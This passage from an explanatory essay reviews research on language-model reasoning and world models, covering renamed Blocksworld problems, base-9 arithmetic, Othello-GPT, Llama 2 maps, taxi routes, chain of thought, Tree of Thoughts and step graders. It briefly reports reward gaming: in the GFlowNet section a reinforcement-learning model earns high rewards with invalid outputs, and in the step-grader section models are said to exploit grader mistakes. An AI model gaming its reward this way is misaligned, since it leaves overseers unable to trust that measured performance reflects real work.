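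The prompt still included every rule, such as the rule that attacking an object requires province, planet and harmony. Each old name has exactly one new name, so a valid plan for one version translates word for word into a valid plan for the other. A conventional planning program does the same work on both.

| What the prompt contained | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
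| Rules and problem only | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| One solved example | 34% | 4% | 2% |
| One solved example listing the facts at every step | 36% | 9% | Not reported |

In one of the researchers' published problems, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to put orange on red. With ordinary names, GPT-4 solved it in two more moves than necessary. With misleading names, it began by "attacking" the object that stood for yellow, which meant picking yellow up from the table. It justified this by listing "planet", the substitute term for being on the table, among the facts that were true of yellow. But the prompt had given no such fact, and yellow was on orange. GPT-4 ended its answer by stating that the plan was valid.

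Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's successes came from pattern matching, since reasoning "should be robust to name change". The drop shows that GPT-4 relied on what the names meant, but not that it was retrieving finished plans. Someone can reason perfectly well about blocks by using what they know about hands and blocks to keep track of what is true. The disguise takes that help away, and words like "attack" also suggest the wrong things. GPT-4 did even worse with random strings, though, which suggest nothing.

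To solve the disguised version, a person or model must work from the stated rules and ignore what the words usually mean. This is close to what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, and GPT-4 could rarely do it. Listing the facts at each step helped a little, raising the number of solved problems from 26 to 54, whereas it had made almost no difference with ordinary names. Riedmiller reports that Kambhampati and colleagues later described language models as a "giant pseudo System 1". That description fits GPT-4 fairly well on these problems.

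### Adding in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules instead of the names. They altered one assumption in each of 11 tasks that models did well, so that the method stayed the same but the answers changed.

One of the tasks was adding two-digit numbers. Base 9 has no digit 9, and the left-hand digit of a two-digit number counts nines instead of tens. In 46 + 35, 6 + 5 is eleven, or one nine and two, which gives a 2 and a carried 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 is 8, so the answer is 82. In everyday notation the same sum is 42 + 32 = 74.

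A model could recall that 46 + 35 is 81 in base 10, because there are only 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers and many of them appear in text. It could also use a routine that carries whenever a column reaches ten. Neither method would work in base 9. Wu and colleagues were looking for a transferable procedure, which carries whenever a column reaches the base in use.

They also checked that the models had understood the change. For base 9, they asked which number comes next (after 18, the right answer is 20). The table gives GPT-4's results on six of the tasks when it was told to think step by step.

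| Task | What changed | Usual version | Altered version | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Working out what a program prints | Positions in a list count from 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Giving the positions of objects in a room | Compass directions turned by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% | 100% |
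| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Completing a set of three in the card game SET | One rule reversed | 100% | 61% | 96% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the chess task and 17% on the room task, so GPT-4 showed almost no ability on the altered versions of either. It kept a good part of its score on most of the other tasks.

Results in other bases suggest that familiarity mattered a great deal, since the procedure is the same in every base. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11. If difficulty depended only on distance from base 10, GPT-4 should have done better in base 9 than in base 8.

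But GPT-4 improved quickly when the prompt included sums with the carrying written out. It got 67% of the base-9 sums right with two examples and 88% with sixteen. In base 8 it reached 99.9%. The gap in base 9 shrank from about 60 percentage points to under 12, though Wu and colleagues stress that it didn't close completely. A model that could only recite sums from base 10 wouldn't have gained so much from sixteen examples. GPT-4 seems to have known most of the procedure but to have often failed to use it unprompted, like the students who could do the algebra for a banana and a bagel but answered 10 cents for the ball.

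"Reasoning or Reciting?" allows that a model can do both. Across most tasks, models that did better on the usual version also did better on the altered one, as one would expect if some of the skill carried over.

### Would people do better?

These drops count against Hinton only if people would show much smaller ones, and neither group tested people on the altered problems. Valmeekam and colleagues showed their participants Blocksworld only with its ordinary names.

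In response to the objection, Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse on the altered tasks in a fixed time, but argue that they would not necessarily do worse with ample time to reason and revise. In their terms, people have the competence but may need time to turn it into performance. This is plausible for base 9, where most adults could probably get the sums right with paper and enough time. Wu and colleagues admit, though, that it is debatable whether their test gave the models a comparable chance.

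In the belief-bias experiments, people scored about two-thirds lower on the invalid argument when it was about cigarettes than when it was about millionaires. GPT-4's score fell much less when Wu and colleagues gave it premises that contradicted common sense, but their arguments were different and the results aren't directly comparable. They also found that all the models had a bias like the human one. The models were more often right when the correct verdict on a conclusion matched the model's judgment of whether it was true in the real world.

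The Blocksworld results count more strongly against Hinton's view. Under misleading names, GPT-4 kept about an eighth of its score when given a plain example and a quarter when it listed the facts. Even the smaller of these drops would take people's success rate from 78% to about 20%. That seems unlikely for anyone with a pencil, since a patient solver could notice that "succumb" undoes "attack", draw the objects and check each move against the rules. But neither group tested people with misleading names, so this is a guess, and some of the people who failed with ordinary names would presumably have failed with misleading ones too.

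### Handing the plan to a checker

Valmeekam and colleagues still saw a use for language models in planning. They proposed that the model suggest plans and a conventional program check them. To test this, they took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed in each of three settings. Whenever a plan was invalid, the checker reported the fault, such as a missing precondition, and GPT-4 tried again, up to 15 times.

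GPT-4 eventually solved 41 of the 50 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, after an average of 3.7 rounds of feedback. It also solved 35 of 50 problems about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. If the 50 Blocksworld problems were typical of its failures, GPT-4 with a checker would solve about 88% of the whole set, more than people managed in a single attempt without feedback. But when the names were misleading, it solved only 5 of 50.

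The arrangement resembles the division that Bengio and Hu wanted, with the checker as a small, exact world model and GPT-4 as the inference machine that searches for solutions. The results on problems with ordinary names support their idea that a separate world model would make answers more reliable. But an equally exact checker hardly helped on the disguised problems, because GPT-4's suggestions were too poor.

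A second experiment supported the same conclusion. The researchers gave GPT-4's plans to a planning program that repairs faulty plans. With ordinary names, the program needed 8.9 search steps on average, compared with 15.8 when it started from nothing. With misleading names, it needed 16.1, so GPT-4's plans didn't help.

A checker also needs somebody to write down the rules. That is easy for blocks and hard for most of the things people plan.

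### Plans of several hundred steps

After OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers began training many of their models to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several such models alongside older ones on 360 new problems, 45 from each of eight planning domains. These problems are far harder than those of 2023, when the Blocksworld problems had at most five blocks. Some of the new Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks, up to 477, and need more than 1,000 moves.

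The researchers gave the models no tools. Each prompt contained the formal rules, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The researchers also ran three leading planning programs for comparison, and Scorpion Maidu did best of the three. The disguised versions used random strings.

| | Blocksworld, ordinary names (of 45) | Blocksworld, disguised (of 45) | All domains, ordinary names (of 360) | All domains, disguised (of 360) |
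|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without this training, still failed every disguised problem. GPT-5, released later that year, solved 152. Corrêa and colleagues think its training for reasoning probably explains the improvement, although OpenAI may have changed other things too. The score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in 2026, fell by only about 6% when the problems were disguised.

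Some of the valid plans ran to more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. Even at 98% accuracy per step, a solver that never corrected itself would complete 200 steps less than 2% of the time, so these models must make far fewer mistakes than that or catch many of them. Long plans are often repetitive, which makes them easier than they look. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom, a well-known strategy that always works. This strategy doesn't require searching for a clever sequence of moves, but the solver still has to keep track of several hundred blocks.

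Gemini's chain of thought showed that it consistently recognised Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure, even though every name was a random string. Recalling a known strategy could have helped it on those four. It never identified the other four, so they better test whether it could work from the stated rules. Disguising the tasks lowered its score from 141 to 134 on the domains it didn't recognise and from 104 to 97 on those it did. A chain of thought may omit something that influenced the answer, but recognition evidently doesn't account for most of Gemini's success.

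The disguise still made the problems harder. Gemini wrote much longer chains of thought for the disguised versions and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. The planning programs typically solve a problem in seconds on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use several orders of magnitude more energy. They accepted any valid plan, however long, and write that conventional planning programs keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

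## Board games and maps as tests for a world model

Planning scores measure how well a model's plans work, but not what the network represents while making them. Other researchers looked inside networks for a world model, which Quanta Magazine compares to a "computational snow globe" that an AI system carries inside itself.

A claim that a network has a world model can mean three things, each stronger than the last:

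1. Facts about the world are *readable* from the network's internal numbers, so that an outsider can work out from them, say, where a city is.
2. The network *uses* those facts, so that changing them inside the network changes its answers to match.
3. The facts form a *coherent* and fairly compact picture, which the network can rely on for questions unlike those in its training.

A cab driver who had memorised a thousand routes would know a lot of useful things about the city. But if one closed street could get the driver lost, that knowledge wouldn't be a coherent map.

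Bengio claimed only that language models lacked a coherent world model. Bengio and Hu wrote that people can quickly adapt to driving on the other side of the road because they reuse most of what they know and adjust the rest. Finding a map or a game board inside a network is evidence against the view that such networks learn only which words go together, but it is evidence against Bengio's claim only if the network can also rely on the map or board in new situations.

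### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so one has to replay the game to work out from a list of moves who owns a square.

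In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four in the centre start full). The researchers did not give the network the rules or any information about the board, such as which squares were neighbours. They trained it only to predict the next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. They trained a second version on about 112,000 championship games.

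The first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. For the championship version, the rate was 5%. To check whether the network had just memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained the network again. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes, small separate programs that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. Here the probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that only took weighted sums of the internal numbers was wrong at least 20% of the time. A probe with an extra layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best point in the network.

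A flexible probe might compute the board from the moves, since the network's internal numbers also contain traces of them. But the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the trained network must have computed most of the board itself. Being able to read the board from the network still doesn't show that the network used it, just as a recording of a lecture may pick up traffic outside that had no effect on what the lecturer said.

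### Changing the board inside the network

In an ordinary game, the list of moves and the board change together, so one can't tell which the predictions depend on. To find out, Li and colleagues kept the list the same and changed the network's internal representation of the board. They adjusted the internal numbers until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and then let the network finish its calculation. Later layers partly restored the original square, so they had to repeat the change in several layers.

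If the network used the board to choose its moves, it should now predict the moves that were legal on the altered board. The researchers counted each legal move it missed and each illegal move it predicted as an error. Judged against the altered board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the change and 0.12 with it. In a further 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, so the network can't have memorised the right answers, and the average still fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

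This is much better evidence than the probe alone. Merely damaging the network would have made its predictions worse, but would have been very unlikely to produce the correct moves for a different board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the simpler probe had failed. Othello-GPT records each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. A white disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single weighted sum gives its colour on both. When the researchers trained the simple probe to detect "mine" and "yours" instead, its accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. They could also change a disc's recorded owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's internal state. This worked about as well as the earlier, more complicated method, and it makes it less likely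 that a complex probe had computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the network.

They also found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, Othello-GPT often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board. A network that always worked out its moves from the board would have to complete the board first. Few squares are empty at that stage, and a disc can legally go on many of them, so a shortcut may be enough to find the legal moves. Changing the board still changed the late moves as expected, so the network seems to have used both the board and shortcuts.

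### Places and dates in Llama 2

A network with a vocabulary of 60 squares is much simpler than GPT-4. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a world model in Llama 2, a family of full-sized language models from Meta. They gave the models place names such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea" and trained weighted-sum probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal numbers. They did the same for the years historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of newspaper headlines.

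They measured how well the predictions fitted with

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²,

which is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the probe does no better than guessing the average every time. The table gives the results for names that the researchers had not used to train the probe.

| What the probe predicted | Number of names | R², smallest model (7 billion adjustable numbers) | R², largest model (70 billion) |
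|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

An R² of 0.91 means the typical error is still about 30% of the spread of the places (the square root of 1 − 0.91). If latitudes had a standard deviation of 25 degrees, the typical error would be around 7.5 degrees, or more than 800 kilometres, which is accurate enough to put a town in the right part of a continent. Within New York City the typical error was about 80% of the spread, only a little better than placing everything in the middle of the city.

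The probe might also have supplied the map. If Llama 2 stored only which country each place was in, the probe could learn where each country is and put every place at its country's centre. It would then score well even though the model had no map. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would give 50%. For the largest model, the share was 7% normally and 16% when the country was left out. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has a map, because it might store which larger or smaller regions each place belongs to instead of its position.

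A model may also contain a readable map without using it to produce answers, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. They tested this in a few experiments. In the smallest model, they found a neuron, one of the network's individual computing units, whose activity tracked release dates. They gave the model three sentences, saying that a song, a film or a book "was written in 19", with the rest of the year left blank. In all three, changing that neuron alone could change the decade the model predicted. When they switched off another neuron, which tracked location, the model became worse at predicting that Mount Etna is one of the tallest active volcanoes in *Europe*.

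So Llama 2 probably used some of this information. The evidence is weaker than for Othello-GPT, where the researchers could say exactly which moves each change should produce and checked thousands of cases. Gurnee and Tegmark also didn't test whether Llama 2 could use its coordinates to work out anything new, such as which of two villages is nearer to a third. They describe the maps as ingredients of a world model, and only conjecture that Llama 2 has a fuller one built on them.

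### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested coherence directly. They used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections to generate directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training example contained only the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer learned from the shortest routes and another from random routes.

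The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest possible route for 97% of the pairs of points that weren't in its training data. Nearly every next turn it predicted was legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection 91% of the time.

Checking whether next moves are legal is a weak test, however, as the researchers show with a version of Connect Four. The board has seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and play continues until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, ignoring the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It fails only near the end, when some columns are full.

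They therefore devised two stricter tests that look several steps ahead. The first compares two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Both should allow the same continuations, so a network that accepts a continuation after one route and rejects it after the other has failed to recognise that they lead to the same place. The second compares routes to different intersections and measures how many of the differences in their possible continuations the network gets right. They also ran both tests on the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained.

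| Network and training data | Same situation recognised | Differences recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10% | 20% |
| Taxi, random wanderings | 50% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 27% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 100% |

The researchers also drew the street map implied by the directions of the network trained on random walks. Their program kept the real intersections in place and used real streets wherever it could, but the map still contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. To test whether random errors could explain this, they added errors to correct directions at the rate the network made them, and the map drawn from those directions was much closer to Manhattan's.

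This mattered when a detour forced the network off its route. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one. Without detours, 99% of the directions from the network trained on shortest routes reached the destination legally. That fell to 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, and to 8% with a 10% chance. The training routes averaged roughly 40 steps, so at 1% per step about a third of routes would meet at least one detour, and about a third failed. A single detour therefore seems to have spoiled most of the routes it affected, which is the trouble with unfamiliar driving that Bengio had described in 2019.

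The network trained on random wanderings did far better. Even with half its turns replaced at random, 97% of its routes were valid. It was also much larger than the first network and had far more data, but size probably doesn't explain the difference, because a third network, just as large, learned from shortest routes under varying traffic and did about as badly as the first on the stricter tests. Random wanderings are full of wrong turns, so they contain examples of how to recover from one, which efficient routes don't.

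These results support Bengio's suspicion that a network can give good answers from a poor world model. They give less support to the idea that a single network can't learn a good one. The Othello network trained on random games had the same design as the one that failed, yet it passed both tests almost perfectly. It also had far more games to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show whether variety or quantity helped more. Better data was enough without a new ingredient, which is closer to Hinton's view.

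### Orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler accurately described the paths of the planets without knowing what force produced them. Isaac Newton later explained those paths with a law of gravity that also covers falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that could predict planetary paths, as Kepler could, had also learned something like Newton's law.

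They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new ones, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then gave it some further training to predict the force on each planet. If it had already represented the orbits in Newton's terms, this should have been easy, because the force follows simply from the two masses and the distance between them:

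F = G m₁m₂ / r².

The network's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by those predictions in five samples of solar systems. It
found a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's. One formula made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and left out distance. When the researchers gave a comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found the right law every time.

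That comparison favored the other program. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so the positions reveal very little about that mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. This could explain some of the network's errors, but not all of them, because the positions do reveal distance and none of the five formulas made the force decrease with the square of the distance.

The failure also does not put the network below human level, since Kepler had no law of gravity either, and Newton published his almost seventy years after Kepler's last law of planetary motion. But it does show that near-perfect prediction need not produce the simplest explanation, which weakens Hinton's argument that predicting very well forces a system to understand. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) is mainly about why the network failed. One possible reason is the network's design, which would favour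 Bengio. Vafa and colleagues note that Lemos and colleagues had recovered Newton's law in 2023 from a different type of network trained on orbits, after modifying its design.

The 2025 study also found a weakness in transformers trained on Othello. The researchers gave boards arbitrary labels, trained a network on a few examples, and checked how it labelled other games. A transformer that had already learned Othello was no better than one with no prior training at giving the same label to games that ended in the same position. It tended to treat different boards as alike when they allowed the same next moves. The earlier test checked only for legal continuations, which such a network learns to produce. Its representation of the board was coherent enough for that purpose but apparently not for others.

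### What this implied about GPT-4

OpenAI kept GPT-4's internal numbers private, so outside researchers couldn't probe or alter them. Anyone judging GPT-4 at the end of 2023 had to argue from other networks, and only the favourable results were out by then. Othello-GPT showed that learning to predict the next token can produce an internal model that a network uses. The larger Llama 2 models had better maps than the smaller ones, so GPT-4 very likely had readable maps too. But it would have been a mistake to assume that GPT-4 had a coherent picture of the world in general. Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and the network that did best had seen 20 million random games. Text is more like champions' games, because people write it for a purpose and rarely record every wrong turn.

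Later work has made it less likely that the Othello-GPT result was peculiar to one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and report that all of them learned the layout of the board. But because the models learned it from Othello games, the result doesn't show how well a model represents things it has only read about in ordinary text.

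The 2024 taxi study also tested GPT-4 on a puzzle in which three people sit in three seats and statements narrow down who sits where. When the statements settled the whole arrangement, GPT-4 always found it. The researchers then gave it different statements that left the same arrangements open. For example, "B is two seats away from C" and "A is in seat 2" both mean that A sits in the middle and leave the other two seats undecided, so the same further statements are possible after either one. GPT-4 treated the two versions alike in only 21% of cases. When the statements left different arrangements open, it recognised only 56% of the differences.

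The 21% score makes GPT-4 look worse than it was, because one disagreement over any of five further statements counted as a failure. A solver that judged single statements correctly about 84% of the time would get the same score if its mistakes were independent. That accuracy is still poor, because the puzzle has only six possible arrangements and GPT-4 could have listed them all when the researchers let it write out its reasoning. They didn't test people, who would presumably also contradict themselves sometimes.

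A solver with a coherent model of three seats should easily solve both versions, so this result fits Bengio's description of GPT-4 better than Hinton's. But this is one small puzzle, and it appeared after 2023. The better evidence available in 2023 was GPT-4's drop in accuracy on renamed blocks and sums in base 9.

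## Search and checking added to 2023 models

GPT-4 did badly on renamed blocks and base-9 sums when it had to rely on its own first answer. Bengio thought the gap might close within a few years, and one way to judge that in 2023 was to see how much simple additions improved existing models. In 2022 and 2023, several teams had models write out their steps, answer the same question many times or search among partial solutions, and they trained other models to grade the results.

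### Worked examples in the prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed only the prompt. Researchers usually showed a model what to do by giving it a few questions with their answers. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the answer is 11. Wei and colleagues added the working before the answer, explaining that 2 cans of 3 balls is 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. The next question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the ordinary example, but after the worked one it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is right.

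Eight worked examples raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The largest GPT-3 model went from 15.6% to 46.9%. Small models didn't benefit. The smallest PaLM dropped from 4.9% to 4.1%, and Wei and colleagues found that small models tended to write fluent steps that made no sense. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to make large models write out their working without examples.

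Written steps give a model more computation, but that doesn't explain the whole gain. When Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots before answering, it did no better than when it answered immediately. Writing the steps after the answer didn't help either. Google's LaMDA scored 14.3% with steps before the answer, 6.4% with dots, 6.1% with steps afterwards and 6.5% with no steps. The answer therefore depended on what the steps contained.

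Writing out steps also helped with problems longer than the examples. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Given only two-word examples, PaLM got 95% right with three words and 63% with four. Without written steps, it failed almost completely. GPT-3 hadn't been able to extend long multiplication to longer problems, but joining letters is much easier.

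### Taking a vote

The program that picks each token usually does so partly at random, so a model can write a different chain of thought each time it gets the same question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains per question and took the most common final answer. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from about 57% to 74%. The idea is that correct chains all lead to the same answer, while incorrect chains mostly lead to different ones because there are many ways to go wrong.

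Voting strengthens whichever answer a model already favours. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model writes 41 independent chains. If each chain has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but if that chance falls to 40%, the majority is right only about 10% of the time. Voting therefore removes random slips but keeps an error that most chains share, such as the answer that the ball costs 10 cents. Voting also needs short answers that a program can count, which rules out most plans and proofs.

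Wang and colleagues also tried weighting chains by the probability the model assigned to them. This worked no better than counting every chain equally, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. The result fits Bengio's view that knowing one's own uncertainty was among the System 2 abilities the models lacked.

### Searching for 24

Voting can't help much when nearly every chain goes wrong at the start. In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers, using each once, to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player who begins with 4 + 9 = 13 can no longer win, because 10, 13 and 13 can't make 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains had failed by the end of the first step.

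They wrote a program that lets GPT-4 consider several beginnings and drop the bad ones. For these four numbers, the search could go like this:

1. GPT-4 proposes first steps, such as 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13, and 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. For each set of remaining numbers, GPT-4 judges three times whether reaching 24 is "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program keeps the five best sets.
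3. From 4, 4 and 10, GPT-4 proposes 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10, and 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. It judges these too, and 8 and 10 can't make 24.
4. GPT-4 multiplies 4 by 6, so the solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on 100 games that people find fairly hard.

| Method | Games solved by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Answer at once | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
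| Majority vote among 100 chains | 9.0% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate at each step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | 74% |

The rise from 4% to 74% exaggerates what search contributes, because the comparison is between a single chain and a search that generates almost as much text as 100 chains. Simple arithmetic is enough to check a finished solution, so one could instead run 100 chains and keep any correct solution. That would solve 49% of the games, so the remaining 25 points are a fairer measure of the gain from search.

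Those 25 points are still impressive. If each chain had a 4% chance of success in every game, 100 chains would solve about 98% of the games (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). The actual chains solved only half, so GPT-4 had almost no chance of solving the other half by writing straight through. The search solved many of those games with the same model.

GPT-4's proposals mattered more than its judgements. The score was 64% when GPT-4 made the proposals and the weaker GPT-3.5 judged them, but only 31% when the roles were reversed. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) similarly concluded that larger models are better at generating ideas but not at telling good ones from bad.

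The game suits the method well because it has three steps and a conventional program can solve it by trying fewer than 4,000 sequences of operations. Yao and colleagues also had to decide what counted as a step and write the search themselves. On 100 questions from GSM8K, a simple version of the method raised GPT-4's score only from 86 to 90. Small crosswords were a better test of search in ordinary language. GPT-4 got 16% of the words right with a chain of thought and 60% with search, but only 20% when the program couldn't go back and try something else. Even with search, it completed only 4 of the 20 puzzles.

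Bengio and Hu had doubted that a system which searches from scratch for every question would scale to hard problems. The Game of 24 takes only three steps, so it can't test that objection. But the experiment does support Bengio's worry that an improvement might come quickly. Yao and colleagues ran it in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out, and spent about $74 on the Game of 24 tests.

### Grading every line

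In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained a model to check solutions to maths problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions with one step per line. People labelled each line as good, bad or unclear, usually stopping at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained a second version of GPT-4 to predict the labels.

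The grader gives each line a probability of being correct, and the score for the solution is the product,

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*.

A ten-line solution whose lines each get 99% scores about 0.90. If one line gets only 20% and the other nine stay at 99%, the score falls to about 0.18. One of the problems leads to the equation 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7). If a solution continued with 5*x* = 6*x* − 7, a good grader would give that line a low probability, because the last number should be 14.

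The system writes many solutions to each question and picks the one its grader scores highest. It solved 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a hard collection, by choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. Some of these problems may have been in GPT-4's training text, so the researchers also used 234 questions from science and maths exams too recent to have been included. With 100 solutions per question, choosing the most common answer got 61.3% right. Using a grader trained only on whether final answers were correct got 63.8%, and using the one trained on individual steps got 72.9%.

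The two graders were trained on different sets of solutions, so that comparison was inexact. But the step grader also did better in smaller experiments where both were trained on the same ones. It sometimes picked a correct solution to a problem that the first model solved only a few per cent of the time. Voting would almost never do that, because the correct answer would usually be in a small minority.

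This is the best evidence from 2023 that developers could add reliable checking to a language model. It was expensive, though, and Lightman and colleagues didn't know how well it would work outside maths. According to *VeriGate* (2026), step graders can still be biased, and a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes. Researchers kept using them, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them "a central component" of methods that use more computation on each answer.

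### Bengio's own method

In July 2023, Bengio told the Senate that his work suggested a breakthrough might be close. Hu and colleagues, including Bengio, published a paper that October that offers a chance to check that hope. They trained a model with 6 billion parameters to produce varied chains of thought in proportion to how good each one was.

Their main reasoning test was adding and subtracting with a calculator that took only two numbers at a time. To work out 7 − 2 + 9, the model had to enter 7 − 2, get 5, and then enter 5 + 9. The researchers trained it on sums with three or four numbers and also tested it on sums with five.

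| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty worked examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary training on worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet training | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The 63% advantage that Hu and colleagues report is close to the average lead over reinforcement learning on the two shorter kinds of sum. The lead over ordinary training was smaller, at 23, 56 and 28 percentage points across the three columns. Reinforcement learning did badly partly because the reward came from a language model that couldn't distinguish good chains from bad ones. The model trained with reinforcement learning learned to produce sequences that earned high rewards but weren't valid instructions to the calculator.

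GFlowNet training was three times as accurate as ordinary training on longer sums. That is a real achievement, since Bengio had been saying for years that networks cope badly with problems unlike their training examples. But the model still got most of the five-number sums wrong, even with a calculator. On the other reasoning task, judging whether sentences from film reviews were subjective, GFlowNet training lost its advantage as the data grew. With 50 labelled examples, it got 87.7% right and ordinary training got 89.7%.

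Hu and colleagues expected larger models to benefit at least as much, but they lacked the resources to test any. They also wrote that their method improves a model's inference but not its knowledge, so it doesn't address hallucination, which Bengio had hoped his wider approach might eliminate. The results gave Bengio some reason to continue the research, but little to expect a breakthrough soon. A year later, *Proof Flow* (2024) applied the method to formal mathematical proofs, and its subtitle still called the work a "preliminary study".

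### When models check their own work

The simplest way to add checking would be to ask the model to check its own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again. On 200 questions from GSM8K, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

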